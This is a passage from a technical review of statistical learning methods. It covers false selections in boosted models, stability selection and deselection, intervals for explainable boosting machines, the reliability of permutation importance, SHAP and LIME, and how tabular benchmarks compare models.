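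Classical variable selection has the same problem. Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues (2020) point out in *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* that the AIC, which is designed for prediction, keeps an extra coefficient whenever its p-value is below 0.157. It therefore keeps about one in six useless predictors by chance. The Bayesian information criterion, which is designed to find the true predictors, has a threshold of 0.014 with 400 cases.

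### Correlated predictors

Correlation makes it harder to tell real predictors from useless ones. Strömer and colleagues simulated ordered predictors with a correlation of 0.2 or 0.8 between neighbours and weaker correlations between predictors further apart. Only the first six had an effect, with coefficients of −2, −1.5, −1, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the linear design.

With a correlation of 0.8, the effects of the third and fourth predictors are largely masked by those of their neighbours, and each has an absolute covariance of only 0.70 with the outcome. The seventh predictor has no effect, but its covariance is 1.65 because it is correlated with the sixth. Even the tenth has a larger covariance than the third, at 0.84, so an analyst who screened the predictors one at a time would choose badly.

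Boosting does better because it recomputes the residuals after each step. The seventh predictor is related to the outcome only through the sixth, so its covariance with the residuals is always 0.8 times that of the sixth. Boosting would never select it with unlimited data, but with 500 cases, chance can erase this difference. In the logistic design with 1,000 predictors and a correlation of 0.8, boosting found on average only four of the six real predictors.

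The risk of choosing the wrong member of a closely related pair can also be calculated. Suppose that the first predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and the second matters only through its correlation with the first. If no other predictor is stronger, boosting starts with whichever fits the sample better. The standard large-sample formula for comparing two correlations gives these approximate chances of starting with the wrong one:

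| Correlation between the two predictors | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 18% |

Moderate correlation is therefore a problem mainly in small samples, while near-duplicates remain a problem in fairly large ones.

### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy is to stop boosting sooner. The one-standard-error rule chooses the smallest number of steps whose cross-validated loss is within one standard error of the minimum. In the example with 50 candidate predictors, it reduced the number of steps from 1,004 to 372. A similar rule, which accepts a loss up to 10% above the minimum, gave 339 steps.

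In the simulations by Strömer and colleagues, both rules reduced false selections but usually made predictions worse. In some settings they also removed real predictors. Probing, which stops when boosting first selects a shuffled copy of a predictor, had much the same drawback, especially when the true effects were curved.

### Stability selection

A useless predictor that fits well by chance in one sample will often fit badly in another. Stability selection relies on this, and Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2015) combined the method with boosting in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*.

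1. Draw a random half of the cases.
2. Boost on that half until q different base-learners have entered the model.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 100.
4. Calculate how often boosting selected each base-learner.
5. Keep those whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

With p candidate base-learners, the expected number of useless ones kept, E(V), has an upper limit:

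E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

The limit assumes that boosting does no worse than random guessing and that all useless predictors are equally likely to be selected. Each useless predictor then has a chance of at most q/p of entering a given run. Two halves of the data that share no cases are independent, so its chance of entering in both is at most (q/p)². A predictor with a selection frequency of π must enter in both halves for a proportion of at least 2π − 1 of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a useless predictor does so is at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1), and summing over at most p useless predictors gives the limit. The proof depends on the halves being separate, so an analyst can't simply use larger subsamples.

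With 1,000 candidate predictors, q = 20 and a threshold of 0.7, the procedure keeps on average at most 400 / (0.4 × 1,000) = 1 useless predictor. Analysts usually choose q and the number of errors they will tolerate, then solve for the threshold.

The assumption that all useless predictors are equally likely to be selected fails in the correlated design above, where boosting is much more likely to select the seventh predictor by mistake than the 900th. A later version by Shah and Samworth uses both halves of every split and doesn't need this assumption, but its limit counts only predictors that a single run would rarely select. A useless predictor that boosting selects often because it closely resembles a real one therefore doesn't count as an error.

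Hofner and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated logistic data with 50, 100 or 500 cases and 100, 500 or 1,000 predictors. Two, three or eight predictors had coefficients of 1 or −1. The predictors were either independent or had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. The team generated 50 datasets for each setting and varied the tolerated number of false selections from 0.05 to 5.

The number of false selections generally stayed within the limit, with a few exceptions when the limit was 0.05 and the analysts made the strongest assumptions about selection frequencies. The procedure missed more real predictors when the predictors were correlated, when there were more real predictors, and when the sample was small. With 50 cases, each run of boosting used only 25, and the procedure found very few of the real predictors. The results for curved effects and a continuous outcome were similar.

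A strict limit on errors leaves out real predictors with modest effects, so predictions can suffer. If two predictors are near-duplicates that fit about equally well and q is small, boosting may select each in about half of the runs, so neither would reach a threshold of 0.7. The analyst would then conclude that neither is reliable, even though boosting selected one of the two in every run.

### Deselection

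Deselection removes base-learners that contribute less than a chosen share of the total gain and then boosts again, without needing hundreds of refits. Strömer and colleagues tested a 1% threshold on 100 simulated datasets per setting, each with 500 cases and either 20 or 1,000 candidate predictors.

With 20 predictors, deselection removed nearly all the false selections. Predictions were as good as those of ordinary boosting, or slightly better, for linear, curved and logistic models. With 1,000 predictors, deselection usually improved predictions, even in the logistic design, where it often left out real predictors too. The second round of boosting uses the same number of steps as the first but spreads them over fewer predictors, so the remaining coefficients shrink less, which probably helps.

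The right threshold depends on signal strength. With a very weak signal, useless predictors accounted for more of the gain, and a 1% threshold dropped some real ones. With stronger signals, thresholds above 2.5% made predictions worse.

Twin boosting also has two rounds, but in the second it favours predictors that had large coefficients in the first. It predicted about as well as deselection but selected more useless predictors. In one linear run it selected about 450 of them, whereas ordinary boosting never selected more than about 100. The two methods ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference.

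*Enhanced variable selection for boosting sparser and less complex models* (Strömer, Klein and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to copula regression, which models two outcomes together, such as a newborn's weight and length. Each outcome has its own predictors, as does the strength of the link between the two outcomes, which creates many more opportunities for false selections. Probing, stability selection and deselection all reduced false selections, but only stability selection and deselection predicted about as well as ordinary boosting. Deselection also handled large datasets better.

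### Boosting with multiple testing

Two papers by economists replace the prediction-based stopping rule with a significance test. *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri, 2026) introduced the method for continuous outcomes, and *Nonlinear Boosting with Multiple Testing in High-Dimensional Generalised Linear Models* (Grivas, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to yes/no outcomes.

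1. For each candidate, fit an ordinary regression on that candidate and all predictors admitted so far. Divide the candidate's coefficient by its standard error.
2. Compare the largest of these ratios, ignoring sign, with a threshold that rises with the number of candidates.
3. If the ratio passes, admit that one predictor and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

At the 5% significance level, the simplest form of the threshold is the normal quantile at 1 − 0.05/(2m), where m is the number of remaining candidates. It is 1.96 for one candidate, 3.48 for 100 and 3.76 for 300.

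In the example with 400 people, A has a ratio of 6.0, and B has 2.1 once A is in the model. If A and B are the only candidates, both enter. If there are also 98 useless candidates, B stays out even though its effect is real.

Despite its name, the method resembles classical forward selection more than component-wise boosting. It refits the whole model by ordinary regression at each stage, so it takes no small steps and applies no shrinkage.

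Kapetanios and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 108 designs, which had four real predictors, 100 to 300 observations and 100 to 300 candidate predictors. Four of the candidates with no effect of their own were proxies that shared a common influence with the real predictors. Each proxy had a correlation of 0.20 or 0.43 with every real predictor. They compared the method with several versions of the lasso and, after selection, refitted the coefficients for every method by ordinary regression.

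| Method | Median share of datasets with exactly the right predictors | Median coefficient error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting with multiple testing | 0.889 | 0.324 |
| Adaptive lasso, one-standard-error rule | 0.842 | 0.353 |
| Lasso, one-standard-error rule | 0.373 | 0.456 |
| Lasso, lowest cross-validated error | 0.007 | 0.776 |

The adaptive lasso penalises a predictor less if its coefficient was large in an initial fit. It did slightly better than boosting with multiple testing when there were 300 observations (0.933 against 0.915). In the hardest design, boosting with multiple testing found exactly the right predictors in only 19% of datasets. The best methods had similar forecast errors, so choosing the right predictors didn't consistently improve forecasts.

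Neither paper included component-wise boosting in its comparison. The closest substitute is the lasso tuned for prediction, which often gives similar results. Its rate of 0.007 suggests that an ordinary boosted GLM would rarely contain exactly the right predictors.

Grivas and colleagues simulated yes/no outcomes with 150 or 300 observations and 100 to 400 candidate predictors. When four predictors were real, multiple testing selected a median of 3.97 predictors and a cross-validated lasso selected a median of 31.11. The real predictors had coefficients of 2 and a variance of 1, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 7.4, an effect that few risk factors in medicine or social science match.

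#### When the wrong predictor enters first

Both papers prove that the method selects exactly the right predictors with probability approaching one as the sample grows. The proofs require a real predictor to outrank every proxy at each stage. Kapetanios and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is x₁ + αx₂ plus noise, and a proxy x₃ is ρ(x₁ + x₂) plus its own noise. The variances are all 1, so the covariances with the outcome are 1 for x₁, α for x₂ and ρ(1 + α) for x₃.

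When ρ = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the proxy has a covariance of 0.72, so x₁ enters first. With x₁ in the model, x₂ scores 0.20 and the proxy 0.15, so x₂ enters next and the method finds the right model. If α is 1 instead, the proxy has a covariance of 1.2 and enters first. The standard version of the method never removes a predictor, so the proxy stays. Component-wise boosting would also start with the proxy, although later steps could reduce its coefficient.

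The 108 designs don't include this situation. All four real predictors have a coefficient of 1 and each proxy is equally correlated with all of them, so, apart from chance, a real predictor always has a higher covariance with the outcome than a proxy does. The high success rates therefore apply to data that meet the condition, and an analyst can't check whether real data meet it without already knowing which predictors matter.

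### Conditions in real data

The simulations give error rates for particular equations, sample sizes and correlations. Most have a few real predictors among many irrelevant ones. All the real predictors are measured, and the fitted model usually has the right form. Real data may not have any of these features.

Strömer and colleagues also analysed quality of life in 3,522 patients with chronic kidney disease, using 54 candidate predictors. They modelled both the average score and its precision, meaning how tightly scores cluster around the average. They fitted each method to 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn from the patients with replacement, and measured the loss on the patients left out of each sample. Lower (more negative) losses are better.

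| Method | Predictors for the average | Predictors for the precision | Loss on patients left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 26.4 | 14.6 | −1,457 |
| Deselection at 1% | 12.6 | 7.9 | −1,442 |
| One-standard-error rule | 8.1 | 2.9 | −1,295 |
| Loss up to a set percentage above the minimum | 7.6 | 2.7 | −1,290 |

Deselection halved the size of the model with a small loss in predictive accuracy, while the loss from stopping earlier was about ten times as large. Many predictors contributed a little, which suggests that quality of life has more causes or correlates than the simulated outcomes did. In an extreme case with 200 equally important predictors, each would account for 0.5% of the gain, and the 1% rule would remove them all. For such data, Strömer and colleagues suggest adding up the shares of the weakest predictors and removing them only while the total stays below the threshold.

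Sauerbrei and colleagues, writing for an international group that develops guidance on observational studies, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend any one selection method. The later simulations add some evidence, but the researchers who proposed each method also designed the tests, and the methods were mostly compared with different alternatives. Stability selection seems to suit an analyst who wants few false selections and can accept missing weak predictors, while deselection seems to suit one who wants a smaller model that still predicts well.

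### Intervals around boosted coefficients

A bootstrap interval shows how much a coefficient varies from sample to sample. The analyst fits the boosted model to many bootstrap samples and takes the range containing the middle 95% of each coefficient's estimates. But boosting shrinks all these estimates, so the interval surrounds a shrunken value.

The six-step model gives A a coefficient of 0.937. A rough calculation with the number of steps fixed at six gives a bootstrap interval from about 0.6 to 1.25. If the true rates equalled those in the data, the true coefficient would be about 1.315, which lies outside the interval. Cross-validation would normally allow more steps and reduce this bias, but resampling can't remove it because every resample shares it.

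Refitting the selected predictors by ordinary regression removes the shrinkage but biases the estimates in the other direction. If a predictor's true coefficient is twice its standard error and the threshold for entry is 3.76 standard errors, then whenever the predictor enters with the correct sign, its estimate is at least 1.88 times the true value. Sauerbrei and colleagues describe the same bias for weak predictors in stepwise selection. Kapetanios and colleagues prove that ordinary intervals are valid after their method has selected exactly the right predictors, but warn that this result doesn't hold uniformly for effects near the threshold.

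### Confidence intervals for EBM curves

EBMs also usually rely on the bootstrap for intervals. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, changed the fitting algorithm so that theory can supply the intervals instead. Instead of adding up the trees, the modified version takes a moving average, so that after b rounds

new function = ((b − 1)/b) × old function + (λ/b) × new tree

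where λ is the learning rate. Each new tree has less influence than the last, and the function settles down instead of gradually fitting the noise. There is no stopping iteration to choose.

The average converges to a value that is too low. If the trees could reproduce the residuals perfectly, the fit f for an outcome y would satisfy f = λ(y − f), so f = λy/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is half the correct value, and the software has to double it. A second version of the algorithm avoids this correction by leaving out a predictor's own function when it computes the residuals for that predictor.

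In the limit, each function is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, with weights that depend on how often cases fall in the same leaf. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the function at a point is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

This result requires several assumptions:

- The true relationship is additive, and its functions have no sudden jumps.
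- The outcome is numeric, with noise of constant variance.
- The predictors are continuous, and no region of their possible values is nearly empty.
- The way the trees split doesn't depend on the outcomes used to fill their leaves, and it stops changing after an initial period.
- The leaves become narrower as the sample grows but still contain enough cases.
- Different predictors don't group the cases in nearly the same way. The faster version, which fits all predictors in parallel, needs a stronger condition that is exact when the predictors are independent.

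Fang and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from additive models with 5 to 20 predictors, repeated each simulation ten times, and compared the second version with an ordinary EBM bootstrapped 250 times. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the target, should be 0.95.

| Predictors | Bootstrap EBM: error | Bootstrap EBM: interval width | Bootstrap EBM: coverage | Modified EBM: error | Modified EBM: interval width | Modified EBM: coverage |
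|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.290 | 0.661 | 2.609 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.545 | 0.373 | 0.788 | 3.069 | 0.951 |
| 15 | 0.563 | 0.675 | 0.453 | 0.900 | 3.520 | 0.945 |
| 20 | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.511 | 1.004 | 3.901 | 0.948 |

The bootstrap intervals have poor coverage because they are too narrow. With five predictors, they extend 0.19 either side of the estimate, while the typical error is 0.51. If the errors are normally distributed, intervals this narrow contain them only about 29% of the time. The intervals reflect how much the fit varies between samples, but not systematic error or the random variation in individual outcomes.

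The ordinary EBM was more accurate in every row, and with 20 predictors its error was little more than half that of the modified version. An analyst therefore gives up some accuracy for reliable intervals. One of the simulated functions had a jump, which the theory excludes, but coverage was still close to 0.95.

These coverage figures are for the model's whole prediction, while a reader of an EBM looks at one curve at a time. Fang and colleagues illustrate intervals for individual curves on a simulated model with four predictors and describe their coverage as good, but this evidence is much more limited. They leave yes/no outcomes to future work, so the theory doesn't yet cover logistic EBMs, such as one for heart attacks.

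## Tests of post-hoc explanations

Researchers can test post-hoc explanations against a known answer, as they do with variable selection. The answer comes either from a simulation or from a model they can read directly.

### Shuffling correlated predictors

Permutation importance, partial dependence and marginal Shapley values all need predictions for people who don't exist, because they combine one person's value of a predictor with other people's values of the rest. For example, in a dataset that records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men. No training case resembles them, so their predictions depend on how the model extrapolates.

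*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), later revised with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, tested permutation importance on simulated data. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten predictors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on samples of 2,000 cases and ranked the predictors by permutation importance.

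When the predictors were unrelated, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two predictors, both with a coefficient of 1, a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked these two above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the predictor with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked them all correctly, because a straight line has the same slope outside the data as inside.

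A simpler simulation shows how shuffling can make an irrelevant predictor appear to matter in a forest. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so almost nobody has a high x₁ and a low x₂. When a tree has to predict for such a person, it uses the nearest cases it has, which are people high on both predictors in some trees and low on both in others. The forest's average prediction therefore changes with x₂ in this nearly empty region, although x₂ has no effect. Shuffling moves many people into the region, so x₂ appears to matter. The problem is different in neural networks. Networks trained on similar data make similar predictions where there are cases but very different ones where there are none, and these erratic predictions increase the loss after shuffling.

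Hooker and Mentch modelled hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest. Temperature ranked high in importance when they shuffled its values and kept the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. This is probably because the new forest could use the "feels like" temperature, which is also in the data.

More recent work mostly tries to detect or prevent the problem. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has distorted a permutation importance. In its simulations, ordinary permutation gave correlated predictors much higher scores than a version that preserves the correlations, but both versions gave similar scores to independent predictors.

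Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, shuffle only the part of a predictor that the other predictors can't account for. They convert each predictor to a normal distribution, regress it on the others, shuffle the residuals, and convert the result back to the original units. This keeps the shuffled values close to real cases. When they reran the ten-predictor simulation, ordinary permutation inflated the importance of the two correlated predictors in the forest but not in the neural network. The network explained about 99% of the variance on new data and the forest 85%, so the network may have learned the linear relationships well enough to extrapolate them.

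Their second example is a warning about regression equations. They fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of predictors to the Boston house-price data, and it predicted better than their neural network or forest. Shuffling one of its predictors, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the average squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. With restricted shuffling, the error rose by 0.72. Shapley values had the same problem. For one case with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the property-tax rate got a Shapley value of 448, and the calculation included a prediction of −1,000. Extrapolation had little effect on the forest.

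A regression with product terms can behave this way when large terms cancel. Suppose a model contains 5x₁x₂ − 5x₁x₃, and x₂ and x₃ are nearly identical. For someone with x₁ = 10, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 3.1, the two terms sum to −5. If shuffling changes x₃ to 9, they sum to −300. A boosted GLM with product terms could in principle have the same problem, although early stopping should make such large opposing coefficients rare. In a boosted GLM without product terms, shuffling is harmless but unnecessary, because the coefficients can be read directly.

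#### Two answers for one predictor

These tests need a true importance to compare with, and researchers disagree about what it is when predictors are correlated. In the ten-predictor simulation, ordinary permutation of the true equation gives each predictor with a coefficient of 1 an importance of 0.167, with or without correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues instead take restricted permutation of the true equation as the truth, which lowers the importance of the two correlated predictors to 0.033 because each adds little beyond the other. These two then rank below the predictor with a coefficient of 0.5.

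*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* objects that understating a predictor's importance is as serious as extrapolating. It proposes adding up small local changes in the prediction along paths that stay near the data, then using the variance of the resulting curve as the measure of importance. In an additive model this is the variance of the partial effect, so equal coefficients on equally spread predictors give equal importance. Borgonovo and colleagues tested a related measure, which gave the same importance to all five predictors with a coefficient of 1. They counted this as a failure, although it is correct by the accumulated local effects standard.

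*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) agrees with Borgonovo and colleagues that it is a flaw if a predictor's permutation importance does not shrink as its correlation with another predictor approaches 1. As with the importance measures compared earlier, this is a flaw if the reader wants to know whether the predictor is worth measuring, but not if the reader wants to know how the equation uses it.

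### Explaining a model that is already readable

An EBM makes it possible to test post-hoc explanations without simulated data, because its own importances serve as the known answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* fitted an EBM to survey responses from about 442,000 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack, then compared KernelSHAP and LIME with the model's own importances. With enough samples, KernelSHAP reached a Kendall's tau of 0.87, but LIME stayed at about 0.63 with any number of samples. These scores mean that KernelSHAP put about 94% of all pairs of predictors in the right order and LIME about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

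The study also concludes that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest predictors, a slight overstatement. Its overlap score of 0.45 is the number of predictors on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with that score share about six predictors, so LIME missed about four.

Some of the gap may also arise because the two methods define importance differently. The EBM included functions of two predictors, which an EBM usually lists as separate terms, whereas Shapley values split them between the two predictors. Even a perfect Shapley calculation might therefore not reproduce the EBM's own ranking exactly.

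### Disagreement between methods and between models

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 even between methods that users treat as interchangeable. It argues that much of this disagreement isn't evidence against any method, because the methods compute different things, as marginal and conditional Shapley values do.

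It recommends checking for ordinary causes first:

1. Do both methods explain the same output, such as the log-odds, and the same predictors?
2. Do they treat unknown predictors in the same way and start from the same baseline?
3. How far is each result from a slower, more exact run of the same method?

Only if the methods still differ after these checks do they really disagree.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. It made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that gave the same yes/no prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. Tree models mostly agreed with each other, but much less with linear models. In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high risk, but the largest factor is prior convictions for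 XGBoost (38%) and age for logistic regression (42%). Thackshanaramana also argues that more data won't remove the gap if the true relationship contains an interaction, because a linear model can't represent it.

"The same prediction" means the same yes or no, so probabilities of 51% and 99% count as the same. Marginal Shapley values depend only on a model's predictions, including those for invented combinations of values. Two models that gave the same probability for every possible person would therefore have the same Shapley values. The disagreement comes mostly from real differences between the models that yes/no answers don't show, rather than from errors in explaining them.

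Reading coefficients directly doesn't avoid this problem. A boosted GLM and an EBM could make the same yes/no decision about every loan applicant while using different predictors.

### Different runs of the same method

An explanation can also change when the model and the person stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently rejects. One run of SHAP ranks loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. A second run on the same network and applicant replaces all three with savings, checking account status and credit history.

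SHAP explanations vary by chance mainly because of the background sample. To estimate the prediction when some predictors are unknown, the software fills in their values from a sample of other people, often 100, so a new sample gives a new estimate. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times with different background samples on four datasets of 392 to 45,960 people, using decision trees, forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. Separately, they kept the background sample fixed and retrained the models.

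Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on the smaller datasets, and resampling the background changed them more on the larger ones. Confident predictions also had unstable explanations. The Shapley values could change little on average while the order of the top predictors changed substantially, which matters because most users read the order.

Two more sophisticated ways of choosing the background did not fully solve the problem. One reduced the numerical differences, but the rankings were about as unstable as with random samples. The other, which replaces the background with a few cluster averages, gave more stable results, but these could be far from the results with the full training data. Using more background people would help, but computing time limits how many can be used. Explaining 9,000 predictions once, with a background of 100 people, took about 24 hours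 on a graphics processor.

Background sampling also affects SHAP values for a boosted GLM. A variable's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the background average. With 100 random people, that average is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, so if the coefficient is 0.5 per standard deviation, the Shapley value varies by about 0.05 between runs. That hardly matters for someone 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, whose Shapley value is 0.75, but it can change the sign for someone close to the mean. Using the averages of the whole training set avoids this and takes almost no computation in a linear model.

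Post-hoc explanations can mislead because of deliberate manipulation as well as chance. Leblanc lists manipulation among the weaknesses of explanation methods, and someone can build a model so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

### Scores for the quality of an explanation

A black box usually has no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers use scores meant to measure the quality of an explanation. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity to explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that removes predictors, on 32 datasets. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. The complexity of the data and the distributions of the predictors seemed to matter more.

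Such results are reliable only if the scores are. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested six scores on damaged explanations. They represented each explanation as one curve per predictor, then either added random noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's heights, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong predictor values. A useful score should rate the intact explanation as better. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each score did so, where 0.5 is chance.

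| Score | What it measures | Moderate noise | Shuffled curves | Average of four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether resetting predictors changes the output as the explanation implies | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Rebuilt predictions | Whether adding up the curves reproduces the model | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | How much small changes to the inputs alter the explanation | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
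| Infidelity | How badly the explanation predicts the effect of random changes to the inputs | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | Whether a few predictors get most of the credit | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | How widely the credit is spread | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

The sparseness and complexity scores usually rated the damaged explanation above the correct one. Noise tends to inflate a few predictors at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated and therefore simpler. Infidelity handled noise well but rated shuffled curves above correct ones. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging curves may favour scores that use curves, including their own, which is based on rebuilt predictions. Even so, a score shouldn't rate a shuffled explanation above the correct one.

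### Can an explanation predict the outcome?

The explanation of a boosted GLM is the model itself, so testing the model's accuracy on new data also tests the explanation. Obster and colleagues consider this a great advantage. They argue that post-hoc tools give only a simplified account of how a black box may reach its predictions, and cannot show how well the explanations themselves predict the outcome.

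Selbæk and Hammer's score can be used to check this claim, because it turns an explanation into a predictor:

1. Train a black box on three-quarters of the data.
2. Use the training data to make one curve for each predictor. Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves. SHAP and LIME give a number for each person and predictor, so divide people into about 20 groups by their value of the predictor and average the numbers within each group.
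3. For each new person, read the height of every curve at that person's values, and add the heights to a constant.
4. Compare the total with the black box's prediction, and separately with the real outcome, on the remaining quarter of the data.

The curves are added without any weights, so a good result must come from the explanation, not from further fitting. Selbæk and Hammer used nine simulated designs and 13 real datasets with 270 to 8,192 rows, on subjects such as spam, wine quality and concrete strength. They explained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and repeated everything over 20 random splits.

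With SHAP, the rebuilt predictor explained 80% of the variance in the black box's predictions on the real data, compared with 71% with ALE, 70% with partial dependence and 54% with LIME. Shuffling the heights of the curves made all four do worse than predicting the average, so the score depends on the content of the explanation. Fitting a weight to each curve raised LIME to 76%, which suggests that its curves carry useful information but are too flat.

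#### Accuracy on the real outcome

For the eight datasets with a yes/no outcome, Selbæk and Hammer report the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | AUC | Gap to the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 | – |
| Additive spline model, fitted directly to the outcome | 0.900 | 0.017 |
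| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.022 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.027 |
| Linear model on the raw predictors | 0.883 | 0.034 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 0.047 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.072 |

The SHAP predictor came within 0.005 of the spline model, with overlapping 95% intervals, and partial dependence was 0.010 behind. There was little room for larger gaps because the linear model already reached 0.883 and the black box improved on it by 0.034. The spline model captured half of that improvement, SHAP about a third and partial dependence about a fifth. Predictors rebuilt from ALE and LIME were worse than the linear model, which needs no black box.

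SHAP reproduced the black box better than partial dependence did in 12 of 13 real datasets, and this advantage comes from correlated predictors. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when predictors are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence in all five simulated designs with independent predictors.

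With a simulated correlation of 0.85, the partial dependence curves explained about 90% of the variance in the predictions of the two tree ensembles, but only 54% for the neural network and 62% for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that extrapolation causes the gap, since smooth models can predict beyond the range of values in a tree's leaves. They also left out one real dataset because the curves for a support vector machine were so bad that they dominated the averages, so the reported averages make partial dependence look somewhat more reliable than it is.

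#### What remains of the claim

The claim by Obster and colleagues is wrong if taken literally, because an analyst can score a post-hoc explanation on real outcomes. The best explanation here did nearly as well as an additive model fitted for the purpose. Selbæk and Hammer think this favours keeping the black box, because it predicts best and a reader can learn almost as much from its curves as from the spline model. They add that accuracy alone can't settle the argument with Rudin, which is also about whether people can audit and contest a decision.

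The other reading starts from the fact that every rebuilt predictor is a sum of one-predictor curves, so it can't earn credit for showing an interaction, as Selbæk and Hammer say. In the earlier example where the outcome depends only on whether a and b match, a tree model that learned the pattern has an AUC of 0.80, but the predictor rebuilt from its flat partial dependence curves has an AUC of 0.50. SHAP does no better, because its values for a are equal and opposite in the two halves of the people with a = 1, and the averaging in step 2 cancels them.

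Skipping the averaging doesn't help, because each person's Shapley values add up to the model's prediction for that person however the credit is divided. Predictions made from the totals alone would therefore test the black box rather than the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that invented values with the same totals would do equally well. They could add curves for pairs of predictors, but someone would have to choose the pairs, which would bring back the fitting they wanted to avoid.

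Selbæk and Hammer explained yes/no outcomes on the probability scale, because forests often predict exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. This choice also puts the explanations at a disadvantage, since even a logistic regression isn't additive in probabilities and its own curves would score below the maximum.

The score therefore measures how much of a black box an additive description can convey, which is only part of what Obster and colleagues were asking. The score also weakens the case for explaining the black box this way. A reader who will see only one curve per predictor can get the same kind of curves from an additive model fitted directly, with an AUC of 0.900 instead of 0.895 and no gap between the curves and the predictions. The black box's AUC is 0.017 higher, but those curves leave out part of the model. The study had no boosted GLM. Its closest stand-in, the linear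 model, was 0.017 behind the spline model, so on these datasets replacing lines with curves raised the AUC as much as replacing curves with a black box.

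## Benchmarks of predictive accuracy

Explaining a black box after the fact only makes sense if it predicts better than a readable model would. Selbæk and Hammer found that black boxes beat an additive spline model by 0.017 in AUC, but on only eight datasets, whereas larger benchmarks cover dozens or hundreds. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model, moving on to an additive one, and measuring how much the extra complexity improves performance.

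Few benchmarks include component-wise boosting, and none of the large ones covered here includes a plain boosted GLM. The closest substitute is penalised regression, such as the lasso.

### How a benchmark compares models

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built a benchmark that developers of new methods now use widely. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, after discarding duplicates, artificial data and data for which a random split makes no sense, such as records that depend on time. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of claims to the state of the art, 30 of the 51 have a yes/no outcome, eight have several categories and 13 have a number. Every model goes through the same procedure:

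1. Split each dataset into training and test rows, using the same splits for every model. Datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows get 30 splits, and larger ones get nine.
2. On the training rows, try the default settings and 200 random alternatives, with up to an hour for each, and score them by cross-validation.
3. Keep the best setting, or average the predictions of several good ones.
4. Score the result on the test rows, which played no part in the tuning.

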